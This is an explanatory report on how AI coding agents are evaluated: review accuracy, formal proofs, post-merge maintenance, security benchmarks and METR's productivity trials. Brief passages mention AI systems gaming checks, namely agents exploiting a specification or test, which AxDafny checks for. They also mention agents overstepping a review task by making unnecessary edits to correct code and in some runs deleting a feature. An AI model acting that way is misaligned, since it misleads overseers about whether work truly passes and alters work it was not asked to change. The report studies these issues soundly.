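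Shen and colleagues measured how often AI reviewers accept faulty changes and reject correct ones, using changes that had already passed their tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 changes at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering. Opus wrongly accepted 67% of the faulty changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no other model or setting did better than 45%. Across all the settings, the models reviewed correct changes 315 times and rejected them 27 times, or about 9% of the time. Two of the three researchers work at a company that puts every change through an AI reviewer, so they had little reason to make such reviews look bad. But it was debatable whether some of the changes counted as faulty really were, so the models may have missed fewer real faults than these figures suggest.

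A reviewer this fallible can still be worth using. In the earlier example with weak tests, 68.6 correct changes and 15 wrong ones passed. A reviewer that accepts 45% of the wrong changes and rejects 9% of the correct ones would leave about 62 correct and 7 wrong. This would reduce the share of wrong changes from 18% to about 10%, but the reviewer would also reject about six correct changes.

False alarms become a bigger problem when the reviewer can edit the code. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), models had to "review and fix" five pull requests that were already correct, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 16 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Claude Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 20 runs and removed the feature in the other five. Telling a model to fix code probably encourages it to find something to fix. Shen and colleagues' reviewers only gave a verdict,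 and were told to reject code only for an unmet requirement or a defect that mattered. It is therefore safer to ask a reviewer for a specific input that produces a wrong result, and to decide separately whether to change the code.

Anthropic reports a much lower rate of false alarms for its own product. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* states that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. But engineers can ignore an incorrect finding without marking it, so the true rate may be higher.

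The agent that wrote a change can also review it, with mixed results. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 real changes that each introduced a defect somebody later had to repair. In one, reordering operations made the program read a stream of data twice, though the data was available only once. All eleven models failed that task, even though the repair takes one line. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the original tasks, but only 14.8% without the later defect. When five of the models were asked to repair the defects from a description, they succeeded 91% of the time, so their main weakness was noticing the problem.

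Self-review raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 5 completed without the defect from 24.5% to 35.8%. But it broke some working solutions, and the share that met the original request fell from 77.8% to 68.4%, so the tests need to run again after any review that changes the code. A different model might share fewer of the agent's blind spots, but *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) leaves this question to future experiments.

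### Review by a person

People can judge things that are hard to put in a test, such as whether the change solves the right problem and whether colleagues will understand it later. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many changes that had passed their tests. In the comparison by Yang, He and colleagues, human reviewers were better than AI at catching code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs.

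Often only one person checks an agent's work. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes research on 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed the code and made any corrections, so nobody else had a chance to notice what that developer missed.

Code reviews seem to be getting less thorough, though agents may not be the cause. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they started working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. Awan therefore attributes the change to wider trends in software development. The developers who worked with agents tested slightly more and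 wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8% longer.

The comparison may miss some of AI's influence, because developers in the control group could have used AI without leaving a trace. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to blame agents for every decline in review that follows their adoption. A team whose main safeguard is human review still has to deal with the decline, whatever caused it.

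*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a related pattern in open-source AI research. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. The gap vanished when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users accounted for it. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate was below 30%.

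### Machine-checked proof

Tests cover only some inputs, and reviewers can overlook things. A machine-checked proof covers every input, but it needs a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, the specification for the discount could be:

```
method OrderTotal(goods: nat, giftCards: nat) returns (total: nat)
  ensures goods >= 10000 ==> total == goods * 9 / 10 + giftCards
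  ensures goods < 10000 ==> total == goods + giftCards
```

Here `nat` means a whole number that isn't negative, `ensures` introduces a condition that the result must meet, and `==>` means "implies". Dafny turns the code and the conditions into logical formulas and gives them to an automatic solver. If the solver can't show that the conditions hold for every input, Dafny rejects the code, as it would the version that takes off $10. For more complicated programs, the author has to add hints, such as a fact that remains true each time a loop repeats. Lean, another language for writing programs and proofs, checks every step of a proof with a small trusted program, so it rejects a proof that looks convincing but has an invalid step.

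Writing proofs has traditionally required expertise that few people have, but AI is getting better at it. The DafnyBench benchmark tests whether a model can restore hints that were removed from working Dafny programs. The best model in the original study succeeded about 68% of the time, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that newer models do substantially better. Restoring hints is much easier than building a verified system from scratch, so researchers have moved on to harder tasks. *Vero* (2026) is the first benchmark in which agents must write both the code and the proofs for a whole repository in Lean.

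Code that is proved to meet its specification can still be wrong if the specification is wrong. If the developer mistakenly writes `goods > 10000` in the first condition and `goods <= 10000` in the second, an agent can prove that its code meets the specification, and a customer with exactly $100 of goods will still pay full price. A specification can also be too weak. If it required only that the total never exceed the undiscounted price, it would accept code that charges nothing. Specialists make such mistakes too, and an audit during the construction of Vero found several that manual review had missed.

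An agent may also exploit the specification, as it might exploit a test. *AxDafny* (2026) therefore checks whether the agent has changed the specification or found a shortcut that lets the proof pass without establishing anything useful.

A proof also covers only the code it was written for. `OrderTotal` could be proved correct and still return the wrong total because the checkout page gives it prices in dollars instead of cents. Proof is therefore most practical for small, critical parts of a program whose requirements are easy to state exactly, such as calculating a payment or deciding who may open a file. Someone who knows those requirements has to read the specification closely, because the proof checker can't verify that the specification describes what the shop wants.

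## What happens to agent-written code after it is merged

Reviewers and tests check a change before it is merged, so some faults appear only later, when customers use the software or another developer builds on the code. Suppose the shopping app's team merges the function that takes $10 off every large order instead of 10%, and three weeks later a customer asks why a $200 coat costs $190 instead of $180. A developer can correct the one wrong line or reverse the whole change, which would also bring back the old gift-card fault. If nobody complains, the mistake may stay in the code for years.

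Researchers have four main ways of following code after a merge, and each would record this episode differently.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it would show here |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Search for commits whose messages announce that they undo earlier work | Nothing, unless the developer reverses the change |
| Later edits | Count the commits to the same file over a fixed period | The repair, along with every unrelated edit to the pricing file |
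| Survival of lines | Trace each line until a later commit changes or deletes it | Which line changed and, if the commit's message is clear, that the reason was a bug |
| Static warnings | Run an analysis program on the code before and after the change | Nothing, because the faulty line is well formed |

None of these metrics measures harm directly. Developers often edit code to expand a feature that customers like, and a line may go unchanged for a year because it is excellent or because it belongs to a page nobody visits.

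### Pull requests up to July 2025

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from public projects with more than 100 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks. Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of them between December 2024 and July 2025, and people opened the rest. For each merged pull request, Kraishan collected every commit over the next 90 days to the file that the pull request had changed most. Kraishan counted a commit as a revert if its message was typical of a reversal.

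| Who opened the pull request | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin, an autonomous agent from Cognition, had revert rates that differed from the human rate by more than chance could easily explain. The combined rate for all five agents was about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but it mostly reflects Codex, which accounted for three-quarters of the agents' pull requests. The combined rate for the other four was about 13%.

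The rates are rough because the method misses cases where a developer rewrites a bad change without calling it a reversal. It can also count the reversal of some other change to the same file, so projects with busy files will tend to have higher rates. All the human pull requests came from 810 projects that agents also worked on, but fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests came from those projects. Part of Codex's advantage could therefore come from the projects it worked on, for example if their developers rarely reverse anything or use different words for reversals.

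Kraishan also counted later commits. Files that Copilot had changed received somewhat fewer than files that people had changed, and the other differences were negligible. When Kraishan divided the later commits by the size of the original change, Claude Code had a median of 0.5 per 100 changed lines, against 5.3 for people. But its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Dividing by size makes large pull requests look durable whatever their quality, because two later commits to the main file equal 4 per 100 lines after a 50-line change but 0.4 after a 500-line change.

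Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns that suggest security problems, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Passwords and similar secrets accounted for much of the gap, appearing in 0.9% and 2.2% respectively. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, though its pull requests were much larger. Per line of code, the differences between all the groups were negligible. A match warrants a closer look but doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code.

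### Projects followed to May 2026

Xia and Miller studied fewer projects in more detail. They chose 182 projects that used agents steadily, with at least ten pull requests from agents and ten from people, and followed them from May 2025 to the end of May 2026. They identified agents' commits by the names and signatures in them. For every line a commit added, they replayed the later changes to see whether another commit had altered or removed it, then checked the result against Git's record of who last changed each line.

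They also sorted the later commits by purpose, mostly based on the commit message and the types of file changed. They used a language model to classify unclear cases. Their most important category is corrective maintenance, which means bug fixes, security fixes and reverts.

By the end of the period, 75.8% of the agents' lines were still unchanged, compared with 65.6% of people's. But the agents' lines were younger on average, so there had been less time to change them. A line merged in April 2026 had been in the code for only weeks. Xia and Miller therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who join a trial at different times. It compares the rates at which lines of the same age are changed for the first time. After allowing for the project and the type of file, agents' lines changed at 1.11 times the rate of people's (95% confidence interval 0.85 to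 1.45), so there was no clear difference in total maintenance.

The reasons for the changes did differ. Bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 46% higher rate than people's, though the confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 108% higher. The absolute gap was modest. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Changes to formatting, build settings and release information affected agents' lines less often, which helps explain why the totals were similar.

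Agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines, and people made the rest. The need for fixes also seems to grow with the share of code that is agent-written. When that share was 10 percentage points higher at the end of a month, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. The figure was similar for commits by people alone.

Agents also introduced 14% more security warnings per changed line than people did, and 51% more of the most serious kind. Xia and Miller counted these warnings by running Semgrep, a program that checks source code for known kinds of weakness, on the changed files before and after each commit. In the files that list a project's outside libraries, agents introduced 10% more known vulnerabilities per changed line, typically by adding a version of a library with a published flaw.

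Results varied widely between projects. Xia and Miller tested six project characteristics that might explain the variation, and only the share of pull requests merged without review had a statistically clear link. For each 10-percentage-point increase in that share, maintenance of agents' lines rose by about 6% relative to maintenance of people's lines. This figure covers all maintenance, including improvements. Together, the six characteristics explained only 6% of the variation between projects. The share also counts people's pull requests, so the result doesn't show that the unreviewed changes were the ones that needed extra work. It fits the expectation that review prevents some later problems, but it is weak evidence for how much.

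### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they measured different things. Kraishan didn't sort later edits by purpose. If a developer corrected the discount function by changing one line, Xia and Miller would record a bug fix, while Kraishan would record one more commit to the pricing file. Kraishan's data could therefore contain a 46% higher rate of repairs that doesn't appear in any of the results. Both studies have a figure for reversals, but Xia and Miller had too few cases for a useful estimate. They estimated 42% more reversals for agents, with an interval from 43% fewer to three and a half times as many.

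The security results are harder to reconcile. Kraishan looked for eight kinds of weakness in three programming languages and counted pull requests with at least one match. Xia and Miller used a much larger set of rules and counted every warning. A pull request with five warnings would count once in the first study and five times in the second. Semgrep raises false alarms too, but it is the better tool for this purpose, which is a reason to give its less favourable result more weight.

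The studies also covered different agents and different uses of them. About two-thirds of the agent pull requests in Kraishan's sample came from Codex, and agents had opened all of them. Xia and Miller counted any commit with an agent's signature, which would include work from interactive sessions. Kraishan's sample stopped in July 2025, only a few months after the main products appeared. Later models are more capable, but developers have probably given them harder work, so the later period could have made the results better or worse.

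Differences in how agents and people label commits could also raise the apparent repair rate for agent-written code. Xia and Miller's classification relied heavily on commit messages, and agents may start a message with "fix" more consistently than people do. Agents also make many of the later changes to their own code, so their labelling habits could affect the rate. The researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and found very few errors, but classifying a message correctly doesn't establish whether the original line was faulty.

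The most serious problem for both studies is that developers chose which work to give to agents. Suppose that bug fixes change 6% of the lines in new features and 2% of the lines in routine updates within six months, no matter who wrote them. Suppose also that new features make up 60% of agents' lines but only 25% of people's. Bug fixes would then change 4.4% of agents' lines and 3.0% of people's, a rate 47% higher for agents even though their code was just as good. If the shares were reversed, agents would look better than people. Xia and Miller compared lines within the same project and type of file, but a new checkout feature and a routine renaming both change source code, so this adjustment can't remove the problem.

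Only random assignment could separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the task. A team would have to list jobs, randomly assign each one to an agent or a person, and follow the code for months. Neither study did this, so neither can show whether the same job would have needed more or fewer repairs if a person had done it instead of an agent. Some of the people in both studies probably also had unrecorded help from AI, which would tend to make agent-written and human-written code look more alike than they are.

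### Complexity and technical debt

Code that works can still contain *technical debt*, shortcuts that make later changes slower or riskier. For example, if an agent copies a discount rule into the checkout, the receipt and the refund page, all three will match until someone changes the rule and misses a copy. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists duplicated logic, needless complexity and fragile assumptions among the faults that a change can have even after passing its tests.

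Two studies by overlapping teams at Carnegie Mellon University estimated how such debt changes when a project adopts AI tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 open-source projects that had added a settings file for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't, and compared how the two groups changed. For example, if warnings rose from 100 to 150 in the projects with Cursor and from 100 to 115 in the others over the same months, the estimated effect would be 150 divided by 115, or a 30% increase.

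*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied nearly the same method to projects that had started receiving pull requests from agents. It separated 401 projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that already used an AI code editor.

| Estimated change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (unclear) |
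| Code complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | −6% (unclear) |

"Unclear" marks estimates that could easily be due to chance. The complexity score, from the analysis program SonarQube, is meant to reflect how hard code is to follow. It rises with every branch or loop, and faster when they are nested. For example, two separate "if" statements score 2, but putting one inside the other raises the total to 3. The researchers added up the score over the whole project, so it also rises simply because a project gets bigger.

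Code growth accounts for much of the result. When He and colleagues controlled for it in a second analysis, Cursor had no detectable effect of its own on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. The projects had more warnings mainly because they had more code. Developers still have to deal with those extra warnings, but they don't show that each line was worse. The remaining 9% is better evidence that code written with Cursor was harder to follow, at least as SonarQube scores it.

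The rise in complexity lasted longer than the rise in output. Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain had disappeared by the third. He and colleagues found that projects tended to add less code after their complexity or warnings had risen, which suggests that technical debt slowed them down. But they estimate that complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel the whole gain. They suspect that many developers also lost interest in Cursor. Output stayed higher in the months when developers were still adjusting their Cursor settings, which supports this explanation.

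A weakness of the second study is that, in the projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so an agent can't have caused it. These projects may have been entering a busy period that made them likely both to try an agent and to write complicated code. With only 73 comparison projects for this group, the matching could do little to correct for this.

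Both studies cover early products, and open-source volunteers can abandon a tool more easily than employees can. It is also unclear how much a score designed for human readers will matter if agents do more of the maintenance. For now it matters to anyone who reads the code, and agents also have to process every extra line.

### A trial with the next developer

A more direct test of technical debt is to time new developers as they work on the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) did this with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, some with AI assistants and others without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to add another feature without AI.

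Developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups had almost identical scores for code quality and test coverage, and felt almost equally productive. The trial found no sign that AI-assisted code was harder to extend.

The study could not rule out a moderate slowdown, though. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and 38 minutes is more than a fifth of the comparison group's time. The researchers had calculated that they would need 128 people in the second phase to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. About half of all participants also took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

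Borg and colleagues randomly assigned the code that developers extended, but they let the developers who wrote that code choose whether to use AI, because some might have used it secretly if told not to. The AI users included more beginners in Java, which might have made their code worse, and the researchers adjusted for this in part of their analysis. Because the developers chose for themselves, the 31% shorter median time with AI in the first phase is a difference between two groups of people, not a measured effect of the tools.

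Most importantly, the experiment tested early assistants. It ran from October 2024 to January 2025, and most of the AI users had GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or an early version of Cursor. The researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. A developer who accepts suggestions a few lines at a time has read most of the code by the end, but one who merges an agent's 500-line pull request after a quick look has not.

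The trial also does not contradict the findings on complexity. It measured one added feature in an application of about 2,500 lines, while the Carnegie Mellon studies measured months of accumulated changes. Most of the trial's solutions were small, so if technical debt comes mainly from the volume of code, they would have contained very little of it. One exception was in the first phase, when a participant with an AI assistant added 10,788 lines, while nobody in the group without AI added more than 660.

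### Security: working code that an attacker can exploit

Security faults can stay hidden longer than other bugs because the software works normally until somebody attacks it. Suppose an agent adds a page where customers of the shopping app can look up an order by its number. The page could pass a functional test, which checks that customers see their own orders, but fail a security test, which checks that they can't see a stranger's order by changing one digit. Almost everyone who used the page would think it was finished.

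Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether the same code both works and is secure. They started with public commits that fixed a security hole in a Python project. They went back to the version before each fix, removed the whole feature that contained the hole, and had an agent write a description of the missing feature that didn't mention security. The agent under test then had to write the feature again. The project's older tests showed whether the feature worked, and tests that came with the fix showed whether the hole had returned. The researchers checked the security tests by hand and rewrote those that would have rejected a different but equally safe solution.

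The 186 tasks in the 2025 study covered 79 kinds of security weakness, and the original solutions averaged 175 lines. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, the best combination of harness and model, produced working code on 57% of tasks. Its code both worked and passed the security tests on only 11.8% of tasks, so about four in five of its working solutions failed those tests.

Newer models do much better. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, maintains a ranking with 200 tasks based on SusVibes. The table combines scores from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with the September results that Compagna (2026) reported for the company in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

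| Harness and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

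The share of working code that is also secure has roughly tripled since Claude Sonnet 4, but more than half of the best models' working solutions still failed a security test. The successors to the two models at the bottom of the table may do better again. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced working code equally often, but GPT-5.5's was secure more than twice as often, so a benchmark that tests only whether code works is a poor guide to its security.

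The harness also affects these scores. In *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026), the model that had ranked mid-table in Claude Code ranked first in Cursor, with 29% of its solutions both working and secure. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in showing that agents need help with security, but its tasks extend an academic benchmark, and the original study also found high functional scores and low security scores.

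Every task in the benchmark comes from a place where a human programmer once made a dangerous mistake, so these percentages don't mean that most agent-written code has a security hole. They also can't show that agents are less careful than people. The original programmers would score zero on security, because the researchers chose tasks that those programmers had got wrong. The warnings that Xia and Miller counted are more informative for comparing agents with people in ordinary projects.

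Zhao and colleagues tried adding security instructions to the request, either by having the agent identify likely weaknesses first or by naming the exact type of weakness to avoid. Both made the code safer, but the share of tasks with working code fell by about 7 percentage points. Today's models may handle the extra instruction better. A warning in the prompt still doesn't guarantee that the finished code is safe, so somebody on the shopping app's team should also write the test that requests a stranger's order.

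## Measuring whether developers get faster: controlled experiments

To measure how much time AI saves on a task, researchers need to know how long the same task would have taken without it. But a developer normally does each task only once, so one of the two times is missing. Comparing tasks done with AI to other tasks done without it can be very misleading because, as in the studies of merged code, developers choose which tasks to give an agent, so a difference in time may come from the tasks rather than the AI.

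Random assignment removes this problem. If a coin flip decides which tasks a developer may use AI for, the two groups of tasks will differ in difficulty only by chance. With enough tasks, those chance differences mostly cancel out, and the remaining difference in speed is the effect of AI.

### What to randomise

| What chance decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks a developer may use AI for | Each developer works both ways, so a small group is enough | Developers may hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI |
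| Which developers may use AI | The trial covers all their work, including tasks they would attempt only with AI | Developers differ widely in speed, so the trial needs many of them, and some will refuse to go without AI |
| Which AI model each developer uses | Nobody has to work without AI | The result shows how much better one model is than another, not how much AI helps overall |

The usual unit of randomisation has changed as AI tools have spread. Companies could randomise developers when autocomplete was new and few people minded working without it. METR randomised tasks in 2025, and in 2026 it tried randomising models, after many developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

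### The company trials of autocomplete

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random group of its developers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Across all 4,867 developers, the tool increased the number of tasks its users completed by 26% (standard error 10.3 percentage points, 95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 46%), so it probably helped, but it is unclear how much. Results varied between the companies, and each trial was too noisy to be very informative alone. Less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and gained more from it.

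A 26% increase in completed tasks is equivalent to a 21% cut in the time each one takes, because a developer who completes 126 tasks in the time that 100 used to take spends 1/1.26, or 79%, as long on each. Headline writers often mix up the two measures.

Another difficulty is that the trials counted pull requests as completed tasks. If a developer with the tool submits the discount fix and its test as two pull requests instead of one, the count doubles although the work is the same. Laboratory experiments avoid this by giving everyone the same task, but that task may be unlike ordinary work. In an early experiment by Peng and colleagues, for example, developers with Copilot were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, a standard exercise that probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

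### METR's early-2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tried to combine real work with a fixed set of tasks. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

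Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs and feature requests, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for it. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, a developer couldn't improve the result by submitting more or smaller pull requests.

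METR paid the developers $150 an hour. On tasks where AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor already included an early agent, which they used on 55% of these tasks. They recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including any corrections after code review.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. After adjusting for the developers' own estimates of task difficulty, tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The difference in the raw averages was 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder by those estimates.

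The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. It had actually increased their time by about 19%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other nine. The table lists some of the 20.

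| Possible explanation | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The developers already knew the code very well | AI slowed them more on tasks of a kind they knew well | Likely |
| The projects were large and complicated | Developers described AI making stray edits in unrelated code | Likely |
| AI's output was unreliable | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions | Likely |
| AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge | It didn't know, for instance, which odd lines older data still depended on | Likely |
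| Developers overestimated how much AI helped | They kept using it while it slowed them down | Likely |
| They lacked practice with Cursor | No clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use | Unclear |
| They did more work on each task with AI | 47% more code for the same estimated time, possibly by chance | Unclear |
| They spent too long waiting for AI | Waiting took about 4% of their time | Unclear |
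| They broke the rules | AI appeared in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was banned | Unlikely |
| They misreported their times | Recordings showed a 25% slowdown, and reported times for the same tasks showed 24% | Unlikely |

The trial was too small to test each explanation reliably, so these verdicts are tentative, but the explanations rated likely are consistent with each other. An expert who can make a change from memory gains little from a tool that needs the task explained and its code checked. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking output. Reviewing and cleaning up that output took about 9% of their time.

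AI was more useful on unfamiliar work. One developer, using a Git feature for the first time, estimated that the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the slowdown to developers in general, and note that their result is consistent with AI saving a lot of time on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some may have preferred to work more slowly with less effort, since one said that tasks felt easier with AI. The only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. This might mean that the tool takes a lot of practice to use well, but one developer's result is very little evidence.

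### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had begun using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, whose projects included smaller and newer software, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February but warned that they were unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
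|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure in this table means that tasks took *less* time with AI, although METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" sounds like a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, describes posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. These posts get the direction right but overstate the evidence. The confidence intervals for both groups include zero, so the data are also compatible with no time saving. Even if the estimate were exact, 18% less time per task would mean about 22% more tasks per hour.

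The main problem was that developers did not want to risk having to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, because they might be randomly assigned to work without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine are ordinary and take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it. The tenth is ideal for an agent.

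| Tasks in the trial | Time without AI | Time with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary tasks | 18 hours | 16.2 hours | 10% |
| One ideal task | 20 hours | 2 hours | 90% |
| All ten | 38 hours | 18.2 hours | 52% |

If the developer holds back the tenth task, the trial will find a 10% saving, however carefully it randomises the other nine. The real saving across all ten tasks is 52% of total hours. METR's analysis would find a saving of about 28% with all ten, because it gives short and long tasks equal weight, but that is still nearly three times the 10% it finds without the tenth.

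Unfinished tasks can bias the result in the same direction. One developer didn't complete any of the tasks they had to do without AI. If developers tend to give up on the longest of these tasks, the completed ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. It thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved these developers, and believes AI sped them up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems right, but the data show very little about how large the improvement was. The new developers' small saving is no reason to think AI helped less on newer projects, because they may have held back different tasks and the two intervals overlap almost completely.

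Running several agents at once also makes it unclear how long a task took. Suppose a task would take an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing a request, works on something else for an hour while the agent runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task took 80 minutes of elapsed time, 33% more than by hand, but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention, 67% less. Elapsed time matters to a customer waiting for a repair, while attention matters more to a team with a long list of other work. A trial can't give a meaningful average if some developers report elapsed time and others report attention.

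### Comparing two models on the same task

METR's latest design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, all participants had the same task of speeding up a program that fine-tunes an AI model (gives an existing model further training). Each had eight hours of active working time, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

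Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because METR chose the task, participants could not hold back work that suited AI, and the speed of the finished program was a clear measure of success.

However, the 1.8 figure applies only to the change from one model to the other. It doesn't measure how long the task would take without AI, and the ratio could be quite different for a task such as redesigning the shopping app's checkout. Making a program faster suits agents particularly well because they can measure every attempt.

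The figure also depends on how progress slows over the eight hours. Suppose people with the older model cut a program's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in the first four hours, but only to 18 in the next four. If people with a newer model reached 18 minutes in 4.4 hours, that model would count as 1.8 times faster, although the two groups' running times would differ by less than two minutes at that point. A different target or time limit could give a very different ratio.

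A larger set of tasks would make the result more general. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating how long each of 50 tasks would take a person without AI, then timing engineers who do them with the latest model. At an average of an hour per task, it estimates a cost of roughly $10,000 per new model. The post suggests having two or three engineers do each task and moving engineers between tasks, so that one unusually fast person doesn't distort the result. The weakness is that the time without AI would be estimated, not measured. But if the same estimates were used every year, a consistent error in them wouldn't affect comparisons between models.

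### Why developers' own estimates mislead

Most evidence on developer productivity comes from asking developers, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's use of such agents. Surveys are cheap and can cover thousands of people, but METR's first trial is a strong reason to treat their answers with caution. Its experienced participants were wrong about whether AI had saved them time, even though they had just done the work.

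The developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their estimates of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Judging the effect of AI is harder because it requires comparing how long a task took with AI to how long it would have taken without it.

The wording of the question also matters. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and another four hours writing four pull requests. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents, and the engineer uses the time saved to write four more pull requests.

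| Question | Calculation | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could the engineer do the old day's work? | 8 hours ÷ 6 hours | 33% |
| How long would the new day's work have taken without AI? | 12 hours ÷ 8 hours | 50% |

The gain in value normally falls between the two. The four extra pull requests are worth something, but before AI the engineer didn't consider them worth an hour each. The gap widens as AI gets faster. In another of METR's examples, AI makes pull requests five times faster, and the answers to the same two questions are gains of 67% and 200%. The gain in value is 124% if documents and pull requests matter equally. An agent might build a detailed sales dashboard in an hour that would have taken a developer two weeks, but it hasn't saved two weeks if nobody would have built the dashboard otherwise.

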